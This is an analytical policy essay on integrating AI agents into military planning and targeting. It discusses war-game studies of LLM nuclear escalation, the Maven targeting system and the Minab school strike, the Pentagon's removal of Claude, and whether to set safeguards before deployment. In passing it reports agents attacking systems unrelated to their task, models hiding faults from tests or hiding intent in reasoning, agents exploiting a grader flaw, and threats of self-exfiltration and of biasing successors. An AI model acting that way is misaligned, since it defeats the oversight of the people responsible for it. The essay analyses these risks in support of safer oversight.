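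Even the language of a model's reasoning can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt left out civilians and ethics, and a nuclear launch always won the game. There were 30 runs for each combination of model, situation and language. Five models launched in at least 68% of runs in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant, and its launch rate depended on the language:

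| Position of the country it advised | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

When Sonnet was winning easily, adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the same English prompt told it to write the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. These rates are weak evidence of what the models would advise in practice, because Touchent designed the game to reward launching and presented it as an academic exercise so that the models would not refuse. The effect of one apparently harmless instruction is more worrying, because a planning staff could easily add a similar one to a prompt.

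This sensitivity can also be useful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 war game with a small model from the French company Mistral, running each variation ten times. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions, of which the unmodified model took about six in ten games. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

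One small model is not enough to support that conclusion. Escalation still rose over the 14 days. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so some of the restraint might have been bad advice. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much calmer, other words might make it more aggressive. The result is a good reason for a staff to test the prompts and settings it actually uses, and to retest after any change.

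### From a model's answer to a commander's decision

None of these studies estimates how often a model would give a real commander dangerous advice. Most have no human answers for comparison. Payne does cite a 2024 experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The fixed lists of options also leave out much of what an adviser might suggest. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject every option on a sample of escalation prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. A working system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its behaviour.

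The simulations are more useful for finding out what a model's advice depends on. If the advice changes with the deadline, the language or when the model is asked again, staff know that one answer is not a sound basis for a plan. People normally decide what to do with the advice, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of the use of nuclear weapons. The effect of a bad recommendation therefore depends partly on whether the recipient notices the problem.

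People can rely on a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or act on a wrong recommendation. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

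In one experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a military target. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. This is encouraging, and training may partly explain it. But the cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, which is very different from approving targets during a war.

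Better systems can make automation bias worse. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. To take invented numbers, suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so an error gets through in 0.5% of all cases. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the reviewers come to trust it and catch only 40% of the errors, that figure rises to 0.6%. A year of good summaries could likewise make the planning staff worse at spotting a bad order.

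### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, has used AI to help commanders choose targets in a war. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Anthropic's Claude works inside it, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Before that war, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues.

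The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because planners had begun identifying targets before the war and several teams can work at once.

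In 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These published figures are old, and Maven may have improved a lot since then, but they suggest that limited capability, as well as lack of trust, can still restrict its use.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, many of them girls. Some counts are higher. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had been part of the base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016.

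As of October 2026, no official finding about AI's part in the strike was public. The Department of Defense had nearly finished its inquiry months earlier but planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public knowledge of the inquiry comes from journalists and their mostly anonymous sources.

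They agree that the military was working from outdated intelligence. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the preliminary inquiry pointed to an error on the target list. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data.

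Accounts of AI's role have changed. Officials initially told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, citing Bloomberg, says that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven. It also says that the school was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into the system with other possible targets, and that the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

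David Petraeus, a former CIA director, told NDTV's conference that he believed a human had made the decision. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a person can make the final decision and still defer too much to the machine. On these accounts, Maven was working from a false record and the people using it did not catch the error, so the failure was not misalignment.

The same record might have led to the same strike without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. AI could even have helped, because a program could have checked the school's website against the target list. But a faster process may leave people less time to notice a mistake. To judge whether that happened in Minab, outsiders would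 need to know who checked the target, how recent their images were and how long they had. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a human had verified the target, and draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would require the department to hand over the report.

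## The case for deciding safeguards before integration

Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target in Minab after the missile had hit the school. People who favour deciding safeguards before integration want a department to answer such questions before it connects a system. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Methods for controlling and checking AI systems may lag behind the systems' autonomy.
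2. Integration makes an organisation dependent on a system.
3. Dependence makes it costly to impose limits later.
4. Some failures are irreversible.
5. So the people responsible should fix the conditions of use before integration.

The argument depends on some of its four premises more than others. Someone who expects safety research to keep pace could still accept the conclusion, because even an ordinary software fault may call for limits that are hard to impose once a staff relies on the software.

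### Whether safety will lag

The first premise is only that safety research may lag behind autonomy, and the evidence that models can hide faults from tests is enough to support it. But remedies may lag behind almost any new technology, and governments don't usually settle every safeguard before adopting it.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, makes this objection well in an interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies in degree and not in kind, so existing liability law is "a massive running head start" and people can work out the rest as they go. He regards the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a defective product. A bad security configuration gave them internet access, their developer had told them to succeed at a test without constraining how, and in his view they did only what they were instructed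 to do.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. But even if Sankar is right, the agents did damage because nobody set constraints before starting them, which is a reason to set constraints first. Liability also makes someone pay after the harm. It is a weaker protection on a command network, where the victims may be soldiers or foreign civilians who have little chance of suing anyone.

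### How hard it was to remove Claude

The best evidence about dependence comes from 2026, when the Department of Defense removed Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the department's classified networks. Before the ban, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

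On 27 February President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but he gave the Department of Defense six months because the technology was already embedded in its military platforms (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The war on Iran began the next day. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The department would consider exemptions only for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists" (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic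 Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Replacing the model on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it would probably take much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes other obstacles. Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. The head of one government contractor said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

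Staff who were still building workflows with Claude also delayed replacing it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks past the six-month deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several described its use through Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that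 such tools are "not just plug and play", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Sankar disagrees. In October he said that the department had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, and that users could choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, because he credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's growth. But the timing partly supports him, because the department finished in just over seven months, during a war, although the contractor had estimated that certification alone would take at least a year. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude.

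The department could do without Claude, but it has not shown that it could do without AI, because it mostly replaced one frontier model with another. Changing suppliers would be a good remedy for a fault peculiar to one developer, but it would not help much with a fault that frontier models share, such as a tendency to behave better when they recognise a test. It also would not help if the department decided that no model should have a particular power, because a new supplier does not replace the staff who used to do the work.

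Quick replacement also creates a problem, because each new model can have different faults and evidence about the old one is a poor guide to them. If certification normally takes 12 to 18 months and the department replaced Claude everywhere in seven months, either the estimate was too high or some checks were lighter than usual, but the public record does not show which.

The case is an imperfect guide to what would happen after a safety failure. Staff might give up a model faster if they had seen it do something dangerous. Here, many thought the order was wasteful and expected it to be reversed, and the courts gave them some reason to wait. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge ruled for Anthropic in August on the wider federal restrictions, and that an appeals court did not uphold the department's own exclusion of the company until 25 September, by two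 votes to one.

The March memo warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with possibly catastrophic results for American forces. Anthropic says the real motive was retaliation. But if the memo was right, the department spent seven months, most of them at war, using a product it considered a potentially catastrophic risk.

### Chinese models in American companies

Models can be harder to remove when nobody knows where they are being used. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes their warning that removing the models once they were established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

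The chairmen's foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more careful. It applies "years" and "billions" to the general pattern set by earlier foreign technology, above all network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The foreword says that replacing AI models "can take months of work", which is close to what the Department of Defense experienced with Claude.

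The foreword's greater concern is finding the models. They are harder to track than a radio fixed to a mast, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without telling the buyers where it came from. A defence ministry that bought one of these products could depend on a model it had never assessed.

The chairmen want to promote American alternatives, so they have a reason to stress the danger. A company that can run a downloaded model on its own computers is also less dependent on its supplier in one respect. But a ministry can avoid much of the search by requiring contractors to name the models in their products before it signs a contract, when that information is easiest to get.

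### Why access tends to widen

The third premise also holds that limits become harder to keep as a system improves, even if nobody plans to give it more power. CNAS notes that a system capable of good intelligence analysis becomes more valuable with access to more data. Keeping its access narrow therefore sacrifices more value with each gain in capability.

Suppose that an agent with narrow access saves a staff two hours on each plan it gets right, and that with wide access it would save six. A plan that it gets wrong saves nothing. If the agent gets a share c of n plans right each week, the price of narrow access is

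n × c × (6 − 2) hours a week.

With 50 plans a week and c at 50%, the staff give up 100 hours a week. If a better model raises c to 90%, they give up 180 hours under the same restriction. If that model can also handle 200 plans a week, they give up 720 hours, or the working time of about 18 people.

One official in the department told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, and blamed restricted access. The official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox on the department's platform. This is one person's estimate, and work at home presumably doesn't involve classified data, but someone who believes in a twelvefold difference will keep asking for the restrictions to be lifted. Another official had told staff not to bring in any work that they hadn't run through AI at least once, an order that can create dependence without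 any change to the software.

Wider access saves hours of work every week, and those hours are easy to count. Harm from it may come once in several years, or not at all, and its probability is uncertain. A staff that reconsidered the restriction every month would therefore see a growing benefit and usually no incidents. It could widen access many times without ever deciding how much risk it would accept.

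Wider access is sometimes the right decision. If a better model also makes fewer serious mistakes, keeping the old restriction may do more harm than good. Staff who decide safeguards before integration therefore also need to decide what evidence would justify wider access, so that they don't later treat the inconvenience of the restriction as evidence that the system is safe.

Governments can also impose limits late if they care enough, as the $5 billion programme and the removal of Claude both show. But they may have to do so during a war, when a hidden fault is especially likely to appear. That is also when losing the agent, or spending weeks learning to work without it, would do a staff the most harm.

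### Irreversible failures

If a staff could reverse every failure, it could connect an agent, see what went wrong and correct it. Failures in much of a logistics agent's work are reversible. For example, a truck that goes to the wrong depot can usually turn round.

CNAS identifies two failures that could be difficult or impossible to reverse. In the first, self-exfiltration, a model copies itself to outside computers and runs where its operators can no longer change it or shut it down. In the second, a misaligned model helps to develop its successors and passes on its faults, for example by writing biased training data or overlooking problems when it evaluates the next model. Both depend heavily on access. A model with no route to an outside computer cannot copy itself there, so a limit set before integration can prevent self-exfiltration, while one set afterwards may come too late.

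Most irreversible military failures are ordinary ones, such as a strike on the wrong building. A strong objection in these cases is that armed forces have always given people the power to make irreversible mistakes, and nobody demands proof that a lieutenant will never give a fatal order. Holding back a useful AI agent can also do irreversible harm, since people may die without it.

This objection shows that irreversibility alone isn't a reason to keep AI out. But an army gets to know its lieutenants over years, and one lieutenant's bad judgement doesn't appear in all the others at once. Copies of a model share their faults, so when one makes an irreversible mistake, others may be about to make it too. The premise therefore supports strict conditions for irreversible actions and for access that could lead to them. It gives little support for applying the same conditions to easily reversed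 work, such as drafting a truck schedule.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The case for deciding safeguards before integration also assumes that doing so saves more time than it takes. Suppose it delays an agent by two weeks, and imposing the same limits after integration would take staff 20 weeks of work. Ignoring irreversible harm, deciding first is worthwhile if the chance of needing the limits is above 2/20, or 10%.

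This assumes that the staff can tell in advance which limits they will need. If the limits they choose have only a one in four chance of being right, the expected saving falls to a quarter, and the chance of needing limits has to exceed 40% for deciding early to be worthwhile. The wrong limits could also do harm.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify or design the controls. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that control has become slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars, for example, when there were a few dozen, but few people then foresaw what they would do to its air and streets. When the effects were obvious, people had already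 chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive.

The dilemma supports the second and third premises, but it also counts against writing detailed rules early. Someone writing rules for military chatbots in 2023 would have had little reason to mention agents that tell one another about a flaw in the program grading them. Detailed rules that sound sensible can also make things worse. For example, a rule could require developers to penalise every bad intention in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that this can teach a model to hide its intent.

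One reply is to choose safeguards that depend less on predicting the harm. A department can require, for example, that an officer be able to stop the agent within a minute, and leave the method open. It can set a date to review the decision with better information. It can also decide how it would withdraw the agent, which is useful whatever turns out to be wrong with it. Collingridge himself thought that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

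The reply only partly resolves the dilemma. Even a general condition requires some idea of what could go wrong, and a condition like "the agent must be safe" is too vague to exclude anything. Review dates also slip, as the deadline for removing Claude did. A department can reduce this risk by making permission expire on the review date unless someone renews it. This puts the burden of argument on the people who want to keep the agent rather than on its critics.

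The ability to stop using an AI system can also weaken over time. If nobody has planned by hand for two years, a written instruction to return to it may be worthless, so staff would have to practise manual planning. A second supplier helps in some cases. CNAS recommends that agencies using AI in sensitive settings consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that a fault in one model is less likely to affect everything and one model can help to check another. Michael also called it a mistake for the department to have relied on a single model, but his reason was that the model might have fallen behind the frontier.

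### Why this is not a ban or a pause

Unlike a ban, which rules out a use whatever the evidence, deciding safeguards first allows a department to use an agent that meets its conditions. If the department had already set those conditions, it could connect a qualifying agent the day it became available, sooner than a department that only then began arguing about acceptable risk.

It also differs from the slowdown Amodei proposes, which would limit how fast companies develop frontier models. Conditions for one agent on one network do not stop anyone from training a better model or using the same agent elsewhere. Sankar told CBS News that governments should regulate the application of AI, as they do in medicine. Conditions for a particular military use would do that, so he mainly disagrees about when to set them.

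Safeguards decided before integration can still allow some risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a risk threshold as a level above which people must act to reduce a risk and below which they may accept it. They take the idea from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of routine living.

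Khlaaf and Myers West, who are critical of military AI, argue that developers have used talk of an arms race to weaken thresholds that democratic institutions should set. One can accept that thresholds should be set before integration without sharing their view of how strict those thresholds should be.

In practice, conditions on integration amount to a ban if nobody can meet them, and to a pause if the official responsible never makes a decision. An opponent of military AI could deliberately set impossible conditions or withhold a decision. To prevent this, whoever sets the conditions needs to specify what evidence would be enough, and the official needs a deadline for deciding.

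### From drafting plans to issuing orders

Suppose an army logistics staff uses an agent to draft 10,000 supply orders a year. At first, the agent has access only to stock levels, and an officer reads every draft before sending it. One draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, such as sending a unit's ammunition to the wrong valley, and the officer catches nine in ten of these errors.

The drafts are good, so the staff give the agent unit positions and road conditions, and the drafts improve. The next year a new model halves the error rate. Reading every draft now seems wasteful, so the officer approves them in batches and catches only four errors in ten. Some of the planners move to other jobs. In the third year the error rate halves again, and since the officer almost never changes anything, the staff let the agent send the orders itself.

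| Year | Who sends the orders | Serious errors in drafts | Errors that reach units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer, after reading each one | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Officer, in batches | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Agent | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The agent has become four times as reliable, but two and a half times as many serious errors reach units. Each step looked reasonable given the one before, and nobody decided that an AI system should command supply units. By the third year, some of the people who could take over the work again have left.

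If the commander had decided the safeguards first, the staff might have begun with the same agent and the same access. But the commander would have written down that no more than one serious error a year should reach a unit. Reading drafts in batches would have failed this condition in the second year unless the officer caught at least eight in ten of the remaining errors. The agent could have sent orders itself only once its error rate had fallen to one in 10,000, a tenth of what it was at the start. Showing that would have taken a lot of testing, and until then an officer would have had to keep reading drafts that were nearly always right.

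Some orders would stay with an officer even at that rate, such as taking fuel from a unit that is already fighting, because nobody could correct a mistake in time. Permission would lapse after a year, or whenever the supplier changed the model. The staff would plan by hand for one week each quarter so that they could still do it if they had to switch the agent off.

These conditions cause delays that might be unacceptable in a war. If the number of orders tripled overnight, the commander might reasonably want the agent to send the routine ones immediately. The written conditions could specify who may permit this, which orders are excluded, and how many days the permission lasts.

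## The case for fielding AI first and correcting it in use

A commander who lets an AI agent send routine wartime orders before anyone has shown that it meets the written limit has decided that waiting is more dangerous. On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a similar decision for the whole Department of Defense in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

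The memo, which also requires "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, gives several instructions about speed:

- The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose models.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that no statute imposes.
- Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
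- Seven priority projects, including Agent Network, must hold a first demonstration with users within six months and report monthly on how fast they are deploying.

Hegseth expects some failures. He wants small teams to put tools in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years", and update them faster than an enemy can adapt. In a speech that month, he said the department would now treat barriers in areas such as testing and approval as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

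Treating delay as a risk is a good idea. If a missile gets through because a better warning system was still in testing, people die, but nobody is likely to record their deaths as a failure of AI policy. An organisation that counts only the harm its AI does will be too slow to use it. The memo's measures have the opposite bias, since they track speed, use and effect on missions, and none counts errors directly.

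Supporters of fielding AI first argue that rivals will not wait, that an enemy could surprise them with new technology, that delay leads to deaths, that the approval rules are out of date, and that use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### What China is doing

China's armed forces are experimenting quickly. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to predict political unrest, detect American ships and submarines, produce deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many things to see what worked. CSET, the Georgetown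 University research centre where the three work, also counted 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in those years.

The requests don't show whether anything worked or whether any unit adopted it. According to The Decoder, the three researchers believe that the United States still leads in computing power and operational experience, but that slow procurement and disputes with companies such as Anthropic are weakening its position.

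Chinese specialists have many of the same worries as American ones. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these specialists had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough, and pointed out that it might be less effective in war. They also seemed worried that the PLA's testing practices were too weak.

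Those articles predate today's frontier models, but the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, has raised similar concerns in 2026. In May it complained that some units had little trust in new equipment and others kept it in storage like treasure, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*. In June it described AI that alters facts to suit its users' biases as a "severe threat", according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026). In November, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argued that AI had hidden the uncertainty in command more deeply in every link of the chain, rather than removing it.

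Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from an official newspaper. Articles insisting that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while AI-related articles rose more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. These articles show what the leadership is willing to print, which may differ from what units do. Lim also describes strong pressure to rely on machines. By January 2026, President Xi Jinping had lost or removed five of the six men he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, and Lim thinks he hopes AI can make up for commanders he doesn't trust.

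Rivals are already experimenting, but there is much less public evidence that China is giving AI agents wide authority. The American department could match the pace of China's experiments without giving its own agents that authority.

### Strategic surprise

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, give a different reason for haste. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares defence planning to keeping two clocks in step. One is the pace at which a country builds its defences, and the other is the pace at which science gives its enemies new options. The first Columbia-class submarine will take about 11 years to build, and the class should serve until late in the century, so its designers had to guess what science would make possible over that time.

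AI makes such guesses much less reliable. One AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic materials, which would have taken researchers about 160 years at their earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. An enemy could make a similar advance in code-breaking or submarine detection and keep it secret. Where an answer is easy to check, a state can set thousands of agents to work on a problem and needs only one to succeed. Generous and colleagues argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would find, so the United States has to run such searches itself to know what it might face.

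This is a strong argument for getting frontier models into defence laboratories soon. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had made one would hide it.

The argument gives less support for connecting the summarising agent to the command network. An agent that looks for new ciphers or explosives can work on an isolated computer, and people can check its findings before using them. Generous and colleagues want frontier models in a broad range of defence work, and they blame slow procurement and a lack of computing power for keeping the models out. But they warn that a rogue AI could threaten the country, and they recommend studying one on an isolated machine, a precaution with no equivalent in Hegseth's memo.

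### What delay costs

Troops cannot benefit from a useful AI tool until it is fielded. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May 2026 that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to the lower "secret" classification within seconds. This made it easier to share with drone operators, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. Sharing intelligence faster could save lives if it contains a warning of an attack.

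Testing can save lives too, so a department has to compare the lives testing might save with those lost to the delay. Suppose a tool would save 12 lives a year and a test would take three months. The delay would then lead to three deaths. If the test might find a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, it is worthwhile if the chance of finding and fixing that fault is more than 3/30, or 10%. A department rarely knows any of these numbers, but the example shows why knowing that delay or haste can kill isn't enough to decide whether to test first. The department can also reduce the harm from delay by using the tool during testing for work where mistakes do little harm.

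The claim about old approval rules is the strongest of the five, and some critics of the strategy accept it. Before software can run on a government network, officials must certify that it is secure enough, which can take 12 to 18 months. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a survey from mid-2026 in which no decision-maker in the department reported a time of under six months. On METR's trend since 2023, the time horizons of the best models grow 7-fold to 18-fold in 12 to 18 months. A staff that waited that long would receive a model far behind the frontier, and its supplier might have stopped maintaining it.

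Kane and Chaudhry would therefore let frequently updated models onto networks with provisional security approval, followed by continuous monitoring. But they would still require a separate, independent evaluation of whether the model does its job. Hegseth's memo lists both the security check and the evaluation among the "blockers". Speeding up the security check makes sense when models change every few months, but passing it doesn't show that a model can tell a missile launcher from a lorry.

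### When use reveals faults

Real use can reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for general-purpose models, within about five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. A fault that occurs once in a million prompts has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but it would probably have occurred dozens of times on GenAI.mil. Users also ask for things that testers wouldn't think of.

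But a fault can go unnoticed. Feedback corrects a system only if someone sees the failure, traces it to the model, and tells someone able and willing to fix it, all before the failure does too much harm.

An incident in spring 2026, which one source told CNN "almost started a war", shows how much can go wrong before then. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives many of the details. An analyst in US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as an intelligence report, which circulated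 across the military. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials took a closer look at the intelligence and found the error.

People caught the mistake and nobody died, as someone who favours fielding first could point out. But they caught it just before the boarding, after the report had passed through much of the system. It also isn't clear that the rest of the military will learn from the mistake. Sources told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and that no single set of guidelines governed how analysts should use the tools. Some officials said the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster.

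Rare faults take a long time to find through use. Suppose staff use an agent 100 times a day, and it makes a particular serious mistake once in 10,000 uses. If they notice every case, they should learn of the fault in about 100 days. If they notice only one case in ten, they should expect to wait about 1,000 days, and by then the mistake will have happened around ten times.

The 30-day rule makes this worse. If the supplier releases a new model every three months and the staff always switch to it, each model gets about 9,000 uses. The chance that they notice the fault before switching is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 9%. The next model may have a different fault, and the staff would have to start again. Some lessons carry over to a new model, such as better prompts and better habits of checking, and the staff can retest each new version on old failures. But Hegseth's aims of learning from use and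 replacing models quickly conflict, because learning from use takes time.

Correcting AI in use works even less well when a fault is hidden or its effects are irreversible. Years of good service won't reveal a trigger that an enemy is saving for a crisis. Even quick feedback may not be enough. Israel's warning about the Patriot's clock was the kind of field report Hegseth wants, but it didn't save the soldiers at Dhahran.

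People also have to be willing to act on what they learn. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time, or for around 3,700 people, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If it is right, the officers knew the error rate and accepted it.

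Learning from use works best when faults are common, easy to see and easy to fix. This is true of much office work and a good deal of logistics, where a department may learn more from a month of ordinary use than from a long trial beforehand.

### Whether an unreliable system is an advantage

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He did not ask for a pause, and said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would first need confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence would have to come before deployment, although he gave no number for how much would be enough. It later emerged that the analyst behind the report on the Chinese ship worked in Bradley's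 command. It is not publicly known whether he had heard about the incident when he spoke.

SecurityWeek's headline attributes caution to "some military leaders", but Bradley is the only serving commander the article quotes giving a direct warning. Others from his command described more modest uses of AI. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, its top enlisted official, talked about administrative work, and Melissa Johnson, its acquisition chief, said the aim was to enhance operators' judgement rather than replace it. Helen Toner of CSET thinks outsiders underestimate how cautious the American military is about new technology. She says commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and strikes on the wrong targets.

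Commanders have a selfish reason to want reliable tools, because a tool that fails often may be worse than none. Suppose an AI tool saves an analyst one hour per report, but each false alarm wastes 500 hours of flying, planning and checking. If the tool adds more than one false alarm per 500 reports, it wastes more time than it saves, even without counting the risk that a false alarm starts a war.

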